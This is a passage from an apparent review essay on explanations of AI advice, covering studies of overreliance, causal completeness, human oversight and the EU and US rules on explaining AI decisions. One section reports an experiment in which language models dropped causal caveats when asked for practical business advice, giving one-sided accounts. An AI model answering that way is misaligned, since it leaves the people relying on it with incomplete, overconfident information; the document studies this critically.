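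People also overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and helicopters. Most gave fairly high ratings. Their ratings fell after they wrote out step by step how a device worked, and fell further after a practical question, such as how to pick the lock. Someone who already believes she knows how infection leads to kidney failure is unlikely to look for a missing step.

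AI explanations can produce a similar feeling. In a 2023 experiment by Greta Warren and colleagues, a system predicted whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, such as that a man would have been under the limit if he had drunk less. Others read causal ones, such as that he was over the limit because he drank a lot. The counterfactual explanations made people more satisfied and trusting, but both kinds improved their predictions of the system's decisions equally. How satisfying a reader finds an explanation is therefore a poor measure of what she has learned from it. It would be better to ask her what the system would do in a slightly different case.

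### Varying soundness and completeness separately

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied whether an explanation's truth or its completeness matters more to people's understanding. They built a music recommender that chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, which are branching series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo.

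To make an explanation less sound, they described the choice of songs with a simpler model than the real one, which in the extreme case had only one feature. To make it less complete, they described less of the system, for example by leaving out a flow chart of the whole process or showing five similar listeners instead of 15.

The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs and said why they thought the system had recommended each one. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the most sound and most complete explanations. The group with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest scores. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that completeness matters more than soundness.

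Each group had only four or five people, so this result is weak evidence. The fuller explanations also contained more of several kinds of material, so we can't tell whether people benefited from learning about particular causes or from having more to read.

The participants' ratings are more direct evidence of whether people notice incompleteness. They rated separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included all the important information. The two ratings were almost the same, with an average difference of 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Even participants given sound but incomplete explanations rated them only slightly higher for accuracy than for completeness, as did those given unsound but supposedly complete ones.

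Kulesza and colleagues count the last group as mistaken about completeness. That seems unfair, because the explanations this group received named a single feature for each song, when the real trees used several. Under the working definition, such an explanation is false and also leaves out causes. One participant correctly noticed that something was missing when she complained that it kept going back to loudness and "not using energy, or like, anything else".

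People can also imagine causes that don't exist. At some point, every participant assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though all the explanations came with a full list of the features the recommender could use. One participant had read the list several times before she asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account. Developers therefore can't assume that users will treat a complete list of inputs as complete.

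### Following advice more, whether or not it is right

A decision-support tool helps most when people follow its correct advice and override its wrong advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A good explanation should help people do both. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful. Such an explanation could make wrong advice harder to reject.

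In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein et al., 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

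Their own experiment shows how explanations can improve decisions without making people better at catching errors. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw 16 advertisements and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. All of them saw GPT-5.1's assessment of each car, and half also saw a short explanation from the model. Three car experts had decided the right answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75 per cent of them.

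| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The increase in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the decrease in the second row is not (p = 0.515). The second row covers wrong advice and is based on only a third as many cases. The results are compatible with explanations either helping or hurting slightly when the AI was wrong.

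Out of 100 cars, the AI is right about 75. Without explanations, people follow about 52 of the 75 correct opinions and override about 10 of the 25 wrong ones, so they make about 62 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow about 56 correct opinions and override about 9 wrong ones, so they make about 65 correct decisions. They gain about three correct decisions because they agree more often with an AI that is usually right. If they agreed every time, they would make about 75.

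The same experiment tested whether people benefit from seeing more of the basis for the advice. Half the participants saw only the AI's overall opinion. The others also saw one opinion based on the photographs and another based on details such as mileage and age. Mishra and colleagues expected people to become more careful when these opinions conflicted.

That didn't happen. When the two opinions conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. When the opinions agreed, people followed correct advice more often (80.0 per cent, up from 70.8) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5). The AI was no more likely to be right when the opinions agreed, because the researchers had made it equally accurate in both situations.

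Across all the cars, showing people the separate opinions made them follow correct advice more often (74.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.8) and override wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent, down from 41.9). With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, this means slightly more correct decisions, but the improvement was not statistically reliable. If the AI were right only half the time and people behaved in the same way, the share of correct decisions would fall slightly, from 55.9 to 55.3 per cent.

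The display was also less informative than it looked. The researchers obtained the photograph opinion, the specification opinion and the overall opinion by questioning the same model three separate times. The model therefore didn't use the two partial opinions to reach the overall one, though a participant could easily have thought it did. The partial opinions weren't independent of each other either, since they came from the same model, with the same blind spots.

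### Good explanations of bad advice

*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) tested how people's beliefs about health claims changed when an AI gave them its verdict, with or without an explanation. Verdicts with bad explanations changed beliefs about as much as verdicts with no explanation. More plausible explanations were somewhat more persuasive on average, but most of the change came from the AI's verdict itself.

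Largely correct explanations can make people more likely to agree with wrong advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested medical decision support in which the AI explained its advice in words, by highlighting parts of an image, or both. The study rated the correctness of each explanation separately from that of the advice. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was comparatively correct, people were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

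We would expect this result if readers check whether an explanation is true but not whether it is enough to support the conclusion. For example, a sentence about a patient's fever and fast pulse can be accurate and still accompany a wrong diagnosis. The result doesn't establish that the problem was a missing cause, though, because the explanations may instead have been true but irrelevant.

When the AI's advice was wrong, people who read verbal explanations were 6.2 per cent less accurate than those who saw highlighted images and 7.3 per cent less accurate than those who saw both together. Participants had also rated the AI with verbal explanations much higher, which suggests that they trusted fluent text too much.

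Explanations may both help and hinder the same person in catching wrong advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with the help of an AI, and measured how often they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But it was also associated with more confidence in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more mistakes.

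This could help explain why studies of explanations so often find no overall effect. It is weaker evidence about causation, because Matschak and colleagues varied only whether people saw explanations and measured trust and responsibility. People who already trust machines may both feel less responsible and accept more bad recommendations.

### Letting people see the evidence

A tool can show people the material behind its advice instead of explaining more. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants. For each of eight claims, an AI gave a true-or-false verdict and said how certain it was, and the participant could open two documents that the AI had used. The participant then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI's verdict was wrong for half of the claims.

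One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false, with 31 per cent certainty. Anyone who opened the documents could see that the claim came from a shortened quotation. The original was about badly placed windmills, and then explained that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

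One group of participants read explanations of the AI's verdict, another read explanations of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the third saw only the verdict and the percentage. For each claim, the two kinds of explanation were about the same length.

| Explanation | Used the AI's verdict when it was right (%) | Used it when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 |
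| Of the uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 |
| None | 72.8 | 35.5 |

The groups didn't differ reliably in how often they used the AI's verdict (p = 0.164), and the effect of explanations didn't depend on whether the AI was right. The group that read about uncertainty used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest correct ones, so it may simply have been more cautious.

Explanations did change how much people read. Without them, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups that had them. People seem to have used explanations in place of some of the reading, with no detectable loss of accuracy in this experiment. Accuracy could fall if an explanation left out something important, because people who didn't open the document containing it wouldn't find it.

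Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI successfully. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8 per cent of their decisions, more than anything else. But every group had access to it, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it. Participants also lost nothing by choosing to do more research. In a newsroom with a deadline, that research would take time, and staff might accept more of the AI's wrong verdicts.

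### The cost of checking

The windmill documents were useful because people could compare them with the AI's answer. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, mainly argues that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only if it makes the answer easier to verify. They argue that most explanations don't do this, and that describing how the AI reasoned isn't enough.

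Their argument matters for causal completeness because it separates two things that a complete explanation might do, which are to show why a tool gave its output and to help a person check whether that output is right. The doctor can learn exactly why the warning appeared from a full account of the sepsis tool's score, but she still can't tell whether the patient has sepsis. But a full account of the patient's illness contains claims that she can check by looking at the catheter, sending a urine sample to the laboratory and reading the steroid dose in the record.

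Still, the account of the score lets her see that the warning isn't an independent second opinion and give it less weight, even though she can't use the account to verify the diagnosis. Fok and Weld's argument makes this benefit easy to overlook.

An older experiment supports their doubts about describing the model's reasoning. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a simple model's help. Some could see the formula that produced its estimate, which is about as complete as an explanation of an output can be. Those who saw it were less likely than others to notice the model's large errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest that such people concentrate on how the model reached its answer and look less closely at the case itself.

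Checking also takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). An AI suggested a way out, and participants could check it themselves or accept it. Across five studies with 731 people, the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a right answer all affected how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Explanations reduced this overreliance in some conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit partly because their explanations hadn't made checking much easier.

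The fact-checking experiment fits this view. It put the documents on the same screen as the AI's answer, and 64 per cent of people opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, an AI answered questions and linked to its sources, and people clicked on a link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The two studies used different tasks, so convenience may not account for the whole difference.

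If the problem is that people don't bother to check the AI's answer, the tool could make them think before showing it. In a method called cognitive forcing, people must make their own decision before they see the AI's. Mishra and colleagues report that this reduces overreliance but takes more effort. Miller goes further and proposes tools that present evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one.

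In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested questions as an alternative to explanations. Their 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. Some received causal explanations of why a statement was or wasn't valid, while others received the same kind of information as a question to answer for themselves. The questions made people better at recognising flawed statements than either the explanations or no help.

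The AI in that experiment was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether questions help people reject wrong advice. They might. If the sepsis tool displayed the question "Would this warning have appeared without your antibiotic order?", a doctor would have to think about a cause she could easily skip in a list. But the question helps only if whoever writes it knows which cause matters. A tool that leaves the order out of its explanation would probably leave it out of its questions too.

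### An experiment that nobody seems to have done

To test whether causal completeness itself helps people, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping the explanation's length and accuracy fixed. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, but one could easily exist because research on explanations is scattered across so many fields.

Each of the closest studies lacks something different. Korman and Khemlani kept the number of sentences fixed, but their participants had no advice to accept or reject and could not know the true causes. Warren and colleagues compared explanations of equal length, but these differed in what they explained, not in how many of its causes they included. Kulesza and colleagues varied completeness and the amount of material together. Madumal and colleagues' study of game-playing agents compared causal explanations with other kinds, but not with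 shorter versions of the same chain. In the car experiment, people saw either an explanation or none, and nobody checked whether the explanations contained the causes of the AI's opinion.

So complete explanations might help people reject wrong advice even if the explanations tested in an experiment don't. But we can't assume they would, because the people who could see the price formula had everything they needed to explain the model's estimates and still missed its mistakes.

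The missing experiment could use the sepsis tool. Doctors would read a series of patient records with warnings, some correct and some false. Many of the false warnings would have appeared only because a doctor had ordered antibiotics as a precaution. Half the doctors would see that the vital signs contributed 40 points and the antibiotic order 25. The other half would see the 40 points and, in place of the order, a remark of the same length, such as how often the tool updates its score. Every sentence would be accurate in both versions.

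If the doctors with the complete version dismissed more of the false warnings and no more of the correct ones, the 25 points missing from the shortened version would have helped them tell the two apart. If they dismissed more of both, the additional cause would only have made them more suspicious of the tool. The experimenter should also ask each doctor whether her explanation seemed complete. Doctors with the shortened version might say yes, and the experimenter could then check whether those doctors accepted more false warnings than the doctors with the complete version.

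## Why people who rely on advice need the chain, and what the rules require

Even without the missing experiment on completeness, there is a simple argument that people who rely on advice need the whole causal chain. It has three steps:

1. Someone who can't redo an analysis can check only what the explanation shows her.
2. She can't find an error in a step that the explanation omits, because the steps she sees may all be correct.
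3. So each omitted step limits how many errors she can catch from the explanation, however carefully she reads it.

Suppose the explanation of the wrong revenue figure on the dashboard describes the figure only as the sum of the day's payments, converted to dollars. A manager checks the payments and the addition and finds no mistake. The error is in the exchange rates, and she would have to see their dates to find it.

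A reader who notices a missing step still can't check it. A doctor who knows the sepsis tool's scoring rule can see that pulse and fever don't account for the warning, but she can't tell what else contributed or whether it was correct.

### How many errors a reviewer can catch

Some invented numbers show how much an omission could matter. Suppose an analysis has five steps and contains one error, which is equally likely to be in any of them. A reviewer finds 80 per cent of the errors in the steps she sees and none of the others. Then:

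share of errors caught = (steps shown / 5) × share found in the steps shown

| Steps shown | Errors found in those steps (%) | All errors caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 48 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 |
| 5, but the longer account is harder to check | 50 | 50 |

With three steps shown, even a perfect reviewer would catch only 60 per cent of the errors. Showing all five raises the share the reviewer catches from 48 to 80 per cent if she checks each step as well as before. If the extra reading makes her less thorough and she finds only half of the errors, the gain shrinks to 2 percentage points. If she finds fewer than 48 per cent, she would do better with the three-step account.

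How much thoroughness falls is an empirical question. The apartment-price experiment is a reason to take it seriously, because people who saw the model's formula were less likely to notice its large errors.

The assumption that errors are equally likely at every step also matters. If 90 per cent of them arise in the three steps shown, a reader catches 72 per cent with the short account and 50 per cent with the harder five-step account. If 90 per cent arise in the two omitted steps, a reader catches only 8 per cent with the short account. A designer who has to shorten an explanation should therefore leave out the most reliable steps, and needs evidence about which those are.

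The model also leaves out independent checks of the outcome. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order a laboratory test without reading any explanation. Suppose such a test reveals 60 per cent of errors, wherever they arise and whether or not the reviewer notices them. Combined with the test, the three-step account catches 79 per cent of errors and the five-step account catches 92 per cent. The second figure falls to 80 per cent if the longer account is harder to check. So with a good independent check, the missing steps matter less, but they still matter. In hiring, an employer may never learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

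The model has other gaps. The reviewer might reject correct steps, which wastes time and can lead her to override good advice. The steps on the screen might not be the ones the tool used, and then she would learn nothing about how it worked by checking them. The model also counts only errors, but a missing cause can matter even when nothing is wrong with that cause, as with the doctor's antibiotic order.

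### What else an overseer needs

Checking an explanation is only part of overseeing a system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person is effective in this role if and only if she has:

- causal power, which means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
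- epistemic access, which means that she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and how to reduce it;
- self-control, which means that she can choose a course of action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk.

The argument about omitted steps concerns epistemic access, but Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose, not perfect knowledge. Overseers need more of the chain when the right response depends on the cause. A worker who sees a robot's arm moving towards a colleague can press the stop button without knowing why the arm moved. But how much weight a doctor should give a sepsis warning depends on what triggered it.

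A complete explanation can't supply the other three conditions. Sterz and colleagues mention stop buttons that don't work and workplaces that ignore the overseer's actions by default. They also describe a job watching self-driving vehicles that is so dull a normal person's mind wanders. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking away from the road, so a better account of the software's difficulties probably wouldn't have reached her in time.

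Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) tested what happens when overseers lose their causal power. In a simulation, 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone in ten critical situations and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. Six actions appeared on the screen, but for some participants an AI system had disabled all but four, two or one of them. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

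Participants with only one available action chose correctly more often in the first nine situations because the AI had left them the right one. They also felt less knowledgeable and less responsible for a crash than the other groups. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four and six actions. Faas and colleagues measured felt responsibility, not actual responsibility, and no real drones crashed. Still, the result suggests that a person who can only approve the system's choice may not see the decision as their own.

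In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. One way to reduce harm is to detect errors, and they say success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. In the calculation above, omitting a step makes its errors undetectable from the explanation, while a long explanation makes it harder for the overseer to find errors that she could in principle detect.

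They also recommend dividing oversight into at least three layers. In their example of a tool that detects bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist can correct a single report, developers can watch for a gradual decline in accuracy and retrain the model, and a compliance officer can enforce the rules. Dividing the work this way can avoid the trade-off between completeness and length. If a doctor checks three steps and an engineer checks the other two, and each finds 80 per cent of the errors in their own steps, together they find 80 per cent of all the errors, and neither has to read the full account. However, developers often work with data collected over days or weeks, so they may find an error too late to help the patient it affected.

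Overseers with no guidance about where errors are likely may try to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants went through every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they asked for information about the AI's capabilities and how it reached its decisions, among other things. These requests from a few overseers don't show that the information would have helped them find more errors.

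### Who is responsible for the decision

Another argument for explanations is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for decisions they had no means of understanding. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make this argument using the case of Herbert, a personnel manager who uses an AI system to help choose among applicants. The system ranks April, a Black woman, too low because of her race and sex. Herbert has good reason to trust the system, which an outside body has accredited, and he rejects April.

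Philosophers widely accept that a person is directly responsible for an action only if she knew, or could have known, what she was doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't responsible for the discrimination. If the developers could not have foreseen this result, they may not be responsible either, and then nobody is responsible for the wrong April has suffered. If Herbert could see that the ranking depended on her race, or on her college and postcode, he could recognise the discrimination, or at least suspect it, and he would be responsible for what he did next.

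In their other case, Herbert thinks April is among the three best applicants, and the system doesn't. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, he can't tell which, so his choice between its judgment and his own is arbitrary. If he follows the system only when they agree, there is little point in having it.

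Some of this problem would disappear if Herbert knew that the system had a much better record than his. Baum and colleagues accept that, but argue that the two records may be equally good, and that a record is hard to establish in hiring because it is often unclear who the best applicant was.

Baum and colleagues say that an explanation typically needs to name only the most relevant reasons, as when people explain their own actions, and that too much information can distract. But they also say that to resolve a disagreement, Herbert needs to know which facts counted for or against April, how strongly, and whether one fact cancelled another. In a variant of the case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Because of the bribe, the system disregards April's Yale degree and also counts the bribe as evidence against her integrity. Herbert accepts the first inference but not the second. If he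 learns only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he can't tell which inference the system relied on.

These two positions are hard to combine. If an explanation gives April's grades and experience as the most relevant reasons but omits a smaller contribution from her postcode, Herbert might know no more about the discrimination than he did before. Yet her postcode could be what moved her out of the top three. Baum and colleagues suggest showing the main reasons first and the rest on request, which would help if Herbert had a reason to ask.

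This case for explanations doesn't independently support the four-condition framework, because Kevin Baum worked on both papers and Sterz and colleagues describe effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

Doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. Citrus fruit saved sailors from scurvy long before anyone could explain why. In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues argue for judging AI advice by the same standard. In everyday practice, they say, a doctor is justified in following a tool that is more accurate than the alternatives, even if nobody can say how its data are causally related to its recommendation. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit couldn't do her job if she had to understand the mechanism every time.

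They also give an example of a causal explanation that misled doctors. Dopamine makes the kidneys produce more urine, so doctors used to give it to patients to prevent acute kidney injury. Trials later showed that it was associated with more kidney injury and more deaths. Each step of the reasoning may have seemed sound, but the drug had effects that the explanation left out. Doctors therefore need to measure what happens to patients even when the causal chain looks complete.

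However, Pierce and colleagues limit their own argument. Accuracy justifies using a tool across a group of patients, but it can't show when the tool is wrong about a particular patient. Accuracy can also fall when circumstances change. For example, a tool that learned to associate a lung disease with one type of X-ray machine might give poor advice in a hospital that uses another. Pierce and colleagues conclude that accuracy is enough for current patients, provided researchers keep looking for causal explanations that will help future ones.

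A tool's accuracy also means little unless its users know what it is predicting. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of prediction models for acute kidney injury that found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models claimed to follow the same widely accepted definition, but many left out urine volume, the best guide to the patient's prospects. Two accurate tools could therefore disagree about the woman on the ward, whose kidneys had almost stopped producing urine, without either being wrong. Any explanation has to start by stating precisely what outcome the tool predicts.

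The objection is strongest against the claim that doctors should never act without a complete causal account. It is weaker against the argument about omitted steps, because the objection concerns whether to adopt a tool, while a reviewer has to decide whether to follow one piece of advice. If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, the doctor still wants to know whether this is one of the cases it gets wrong.

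Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives a different reply, which accepts that only outcomes matter. In high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, so its accuracy can differ from the tool's. In one study he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent after seeing advice from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases.

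People can also rely on a tool too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those helped by an AI that was 85 per cent accurate made worse decisions than those helped by one that was 75 per cent accurate. They spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the material. So a hospital or company could end up with worse decisions after switching to a more accurate tool.

These studies support Buijsman's claim that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. He concedes that the usual explanation methods have done little or nothing to improve how people use advice. He attributes this to the quality of the explanations, since people who read them were also no better at predicting what the system would do. That is plausible, and he cites a few studies, including the maze experiments, in which explanations that made checking easier reduced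 overreliance. But if he is right, the case for better explanations still rests largely on explanations that nobody has built. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque tool leads to better results in practice, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

He proposes changing what the tool does. One system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them, instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then diagnoses the patient from test results she understands, and can explain the diagnosis fully without mentioning the AI. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined the images independently, and either could send a patient for further tests.

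Both arrangements provide the independent check described in the calculation, so a missing step in the AI's reasoning matters less, but they don't eliminate the problem. If the sepsis system never suggests the right diagnosis, the doctor's explanation can omit the disease even if every step is sound. Someone would also have to explain why the system failed to suggest it.

### Advice that leaves out the doubt

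Language models can omit an important qualification even when they are able to state it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) gave four models six descriptions of companies that had adopted AI. In one, firms that used AI had labour costs 15 per cent lower on average. The AI might have reduced the costs, but the firms that used it might also have differed from the others in size or industry. The data in all six descriptions were too weak to establish a cause.

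One version of the prompt asked the model to examine the data academically, in terms of causal relationships. Another asked for advice on a management decision, in a form suitable for a meeting. Each model answered each version of each description ten times, for a total of 480 answers. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it identified a specific alternative explanation or a specific limit of the evidence. Vague remarks such as "please consider carefully" did not count. In a second experiment, he repeated the requests for advice and then asked each model to reconsider its answer in terms of causal relationships.

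| Model | Cautious in academic answers (%) | Cautious in advice (%) | Cautious after reconsidering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 100 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

Nearly all the cautious advice came from one description, whose prompt asked how the company should judge whether to introduce AI. The prompts for the other five asked for help with a proposal or an explanation that took the decision for granted, and only one of the 200 answers to them was cautious.

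Okumura suggests that the models' training to be helpful suppresses their caution when someone wants practical advice. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the academic prompt and the request to reconsider both included an instruction to think about causal relationships, and the request for advice didn't. The models may have discussed causes only when instructed to. To separate these explanations, he would need an academic prompt that doesn't mention causes, or a request for advice that does.

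There are other reasons to be cautious about the numbers. All the prompts were in Japanese and about adopting AI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers, including its own, and the only person who checked the scoring was Okumura himself, on 50 of that model's answers. But the difference is so large that scoring errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

Whatever the reason for the omission, it affects the person who gets the advice. A manager who asks how to present the lower labour costs to her board gets an explanation in which AI leads to savings. It leaves out the possibility that larger firms were both more likely to adopt AI and cheaper to run. She can check the 15 per cent figure and find it correct. Unlike the manager with the wrong exchange rates, she could probably get the missing information by adding one sentence to her request. But she would have to know that the cause was still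 uncertain, and the answer left that out.

### What the rules require

None of the main US and EU legal rules on AI advice uses causal completeness as its standard. The rules differ in who receives the explanation and which parts of the chain it must cover.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it has to cover | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical software | The health professional | The basis of the recommendation | A full account of the patient's illness |
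| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | How to interpret and use the output, including the system's limits | The full chain behind a particular output |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | What she needs to monitor, interpret and override it | The full chain behind a particular output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Lesser factors and the system's internal steps |
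| EU data protection law, under the judgment in C-203/22 | The person affected by an automated decision | The procedure and principles used on her data | The algorithm and a list of every step |

The US rule comes closest to the doctor's situation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must enable them to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, even if it gives good explanations for its recommendations.

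The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It replaced a 2022 version and isn't legally binding. It recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, the medical information it uses, the logic or methods behind its recommendations, and the evidence that they work. The professional should also see relevant information about the individual patient, including whether any data are missing. The new version is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the professional must still be able to review the basis for that recommendation.

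If the sepsis tool followed this guidance, the doctor would learn that it uses antibiotic orders and adds up points. She could then work out that her own order had contributed to the warning. The guidance may not require the screen to show that the 25 points pushed this patient's score over the threshold. The tool wouldn't have to trace the infection back to the catheter, because the rule concerns the basis of the recommendation, not the full history of the illness.

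Independent review is required only for the exemption, not for all clinical software. A company whose software doesn't qualify can still sell it as a medical device if it meets the FDA's requirements for devices, which may include evidence that it is safe and effective. The sepsis tool would probably have to take this route, because a doctor facing an emergency may not have time to review the basis of a warning. US law therefore leaves room for both sides of the argument about accuracy.

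The EU AI Act's main duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers' instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any capability it has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13 does not require an explanation for every output, let alone a complete one.

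Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system. These provisions cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. Herbert would need enough information to interpret April's ranking, but Article 14 does not expressly entitle him to know all the factors that were jointly sufficient for it.

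Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Article 86 is for people like April. If a decision significantly affects someone and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't define "main", so a company might omit a postcode that made a small but decisive difference. April can use the explanation to challenge a mistake, but because it comes after the decision, it is too late to help Herbert avoid one.

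The right in Article 86 applies only to systems that the Act lists by use, except those for critical infrastructure. A patient would therefore have no claim under it if a sepsis tool was high-risk only because it was a medical device. The starting date is less clear than for the other two articles. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk duties, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until that classification applies.

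The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a related right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. She wanted to know how the assessment had reached that result.

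The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she might not be able to follow them.

An explanation can still be causally complete, because completeness depends on the level of detail. The bank in Beckers's example grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times her savings is more than 225,000. That sentence, together with her income and savings, completely explains a refusal at the level that matters to her, and it is much shorter than a printout of the bank's software.

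The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and savings of 20,000 might learn that she would have got the loan with savings of more than 35,000. This is useful, but she still wouldn't know how the bank weighs savings against income. Such an explanation could also hide discrimination, as with the bank that didn't tell a rejected applicant it would have accepted a man. The requirement to explain the principles actually used should prevent this, but an applicant would struggle to discover that the bank had broken it.

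The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held in an earlier case that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. If a doctor considers a warning and then makes her own decision, the rule usually would not cover the patient.

Companies may want to keep parts of the explanation secret to protect their business. The Court held that they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the customer may see. The authority or court can therefore check steps that the customer's explanation leaves out, but usually only after she has suspected a problem and complained.
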